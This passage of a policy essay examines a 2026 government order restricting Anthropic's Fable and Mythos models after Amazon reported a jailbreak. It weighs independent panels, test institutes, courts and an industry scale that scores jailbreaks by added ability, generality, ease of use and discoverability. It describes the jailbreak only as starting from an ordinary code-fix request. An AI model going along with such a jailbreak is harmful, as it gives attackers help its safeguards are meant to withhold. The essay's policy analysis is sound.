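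Secrets about software flaws usually become harmless sooner, because researchers can publish the details once programmers have fixed the flaw. Most of the flaws in Amazon's report were already public. Officials had some reason to keep the jailbreak technique secret until Anthropic blocked it, but much less afterwards.

Even in biology, evaluators can publish a result without the dangerous details. Anthropic, for example, reported how biologists scored on a written plan with and without its model, but did not publish the plans. Readers learn the size of the effect, though they still have to trust the graders.

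The 1996 committee's finding therefore applies only partly to AI. People without clearances can debate privacy, competition and who should hold power over AI. But the case for restricting a model depends heavily on how much it helps an attacker, and the best evidence about that is often the most dangerous to publish.

Much of this evidence also belongs to companies. A company may exaggerate the danger, because a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive to customers and investors, and strict rules may burden smaller rivals. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A company may also play down a danger when a control threatens its product. By June 2026 Anthropic had filed to go public, and its latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion. It had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release and that Fable, with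 its filters, was not. The two statements are consistent, but both suited the company's interests.

### What could have settled the dispute in June

The security professionals' open letter against the order also asked for a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. An independent check can help a great deal even if it makes mistakes. Suppose a panel reviews the officials' warnings that meant only a 25 percent chance of danger, and confirms 80 percent of the correct ones and 10 percent of the false ones. The chance of danger then rises to 73 percent when the panel confirms a warning and falls to 7 percent when it does not.

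A panel of experts with security clearances and no stake in Anthropic or its rivals could have read Amazon's report, repeated its requests on other models and seen any intelligence about China. It could have told the public whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new and whether the fear of spies had a basis, without revealing the details. It could not have settled how much risk the country should accept. A panel asked only about the jailbreak would also have missed the issue of spies, much as the Skipjack panel's report missed the flaw in the escrow mechanism.

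**Government test institutes.** CAISI already tests models by agreement with the leading laboratories, so in June it could have published scores comparing the jailbroken Fable with GPT-5.5. But it belongs to the department that issued the order, and its staff would have contradicted their own secretary, Lutnick, if the scores had favoured Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute does not answer to Lutnick and had also tested Fable's safeguards before release. But his order, read literally, barred the institute's British staff from using the models without a licence.

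Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and Fable had been public for only three days when the order arrived. An outside assessor working inside the company with access to those records could have checked whether anyone outside Amazon had used the technique, and could have reported whether Anthropic had refused to fix it, as Sacks claimed. But an assessor whom the company pays and can dismiss may come to share its interests, and would probably not see the government's intelligence.

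Hoefer thinks the important choice is between an incremental test, which measures the risk a model adds, and a capability test, which restricts any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. If Anthropic's results are right, Fable would have passed the incremental test. Under the capability test, GPT-5.5 should have faced the same restriction as Fable. An administration official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar set by Mythos, but the government had not published that bar. Hoefer takes the capability test seriously because a government that waits for proof may act after the ability has spread.

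Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a technique adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first two but might score higher on the last, since it began with an ordinary request to fix code. A shared scale would have given both sides the same terms to argue in. But companies alone should not set the score at which the government may act, since they would be setting limits on their own products.

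Only a court could have given a binding answer on whether using a model remotely is an export. A quick ruling would have been hard to get, because the 2018 law exempts most export control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review. With more time, judges can examine the government's evidence. In Anthropic's separate fight with the Pentagon, the government had to submit the record behind its decision to label the company a supply chain risk. The judge called that record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'* that the judge also found that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics.

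That ruling came in August, about six months after the government acted. Judges can also disagree, as when a divided appeals court panel in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain. The company has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", so Anthropic had to negotiate while its two best models were offline and the government was under no deadline. If officials had needed to justify the order to a judge within seven days to keep it in force, they would have had to present their evidence by 19 June. The 45-day limit on the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would have made no difference, because Lutnick's order ended after 18 days. A short limit could let a dangerous model return before officials had finished testing it, so a law might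 let them renew an order once if a cleared panel had seen the evidence and agreed.
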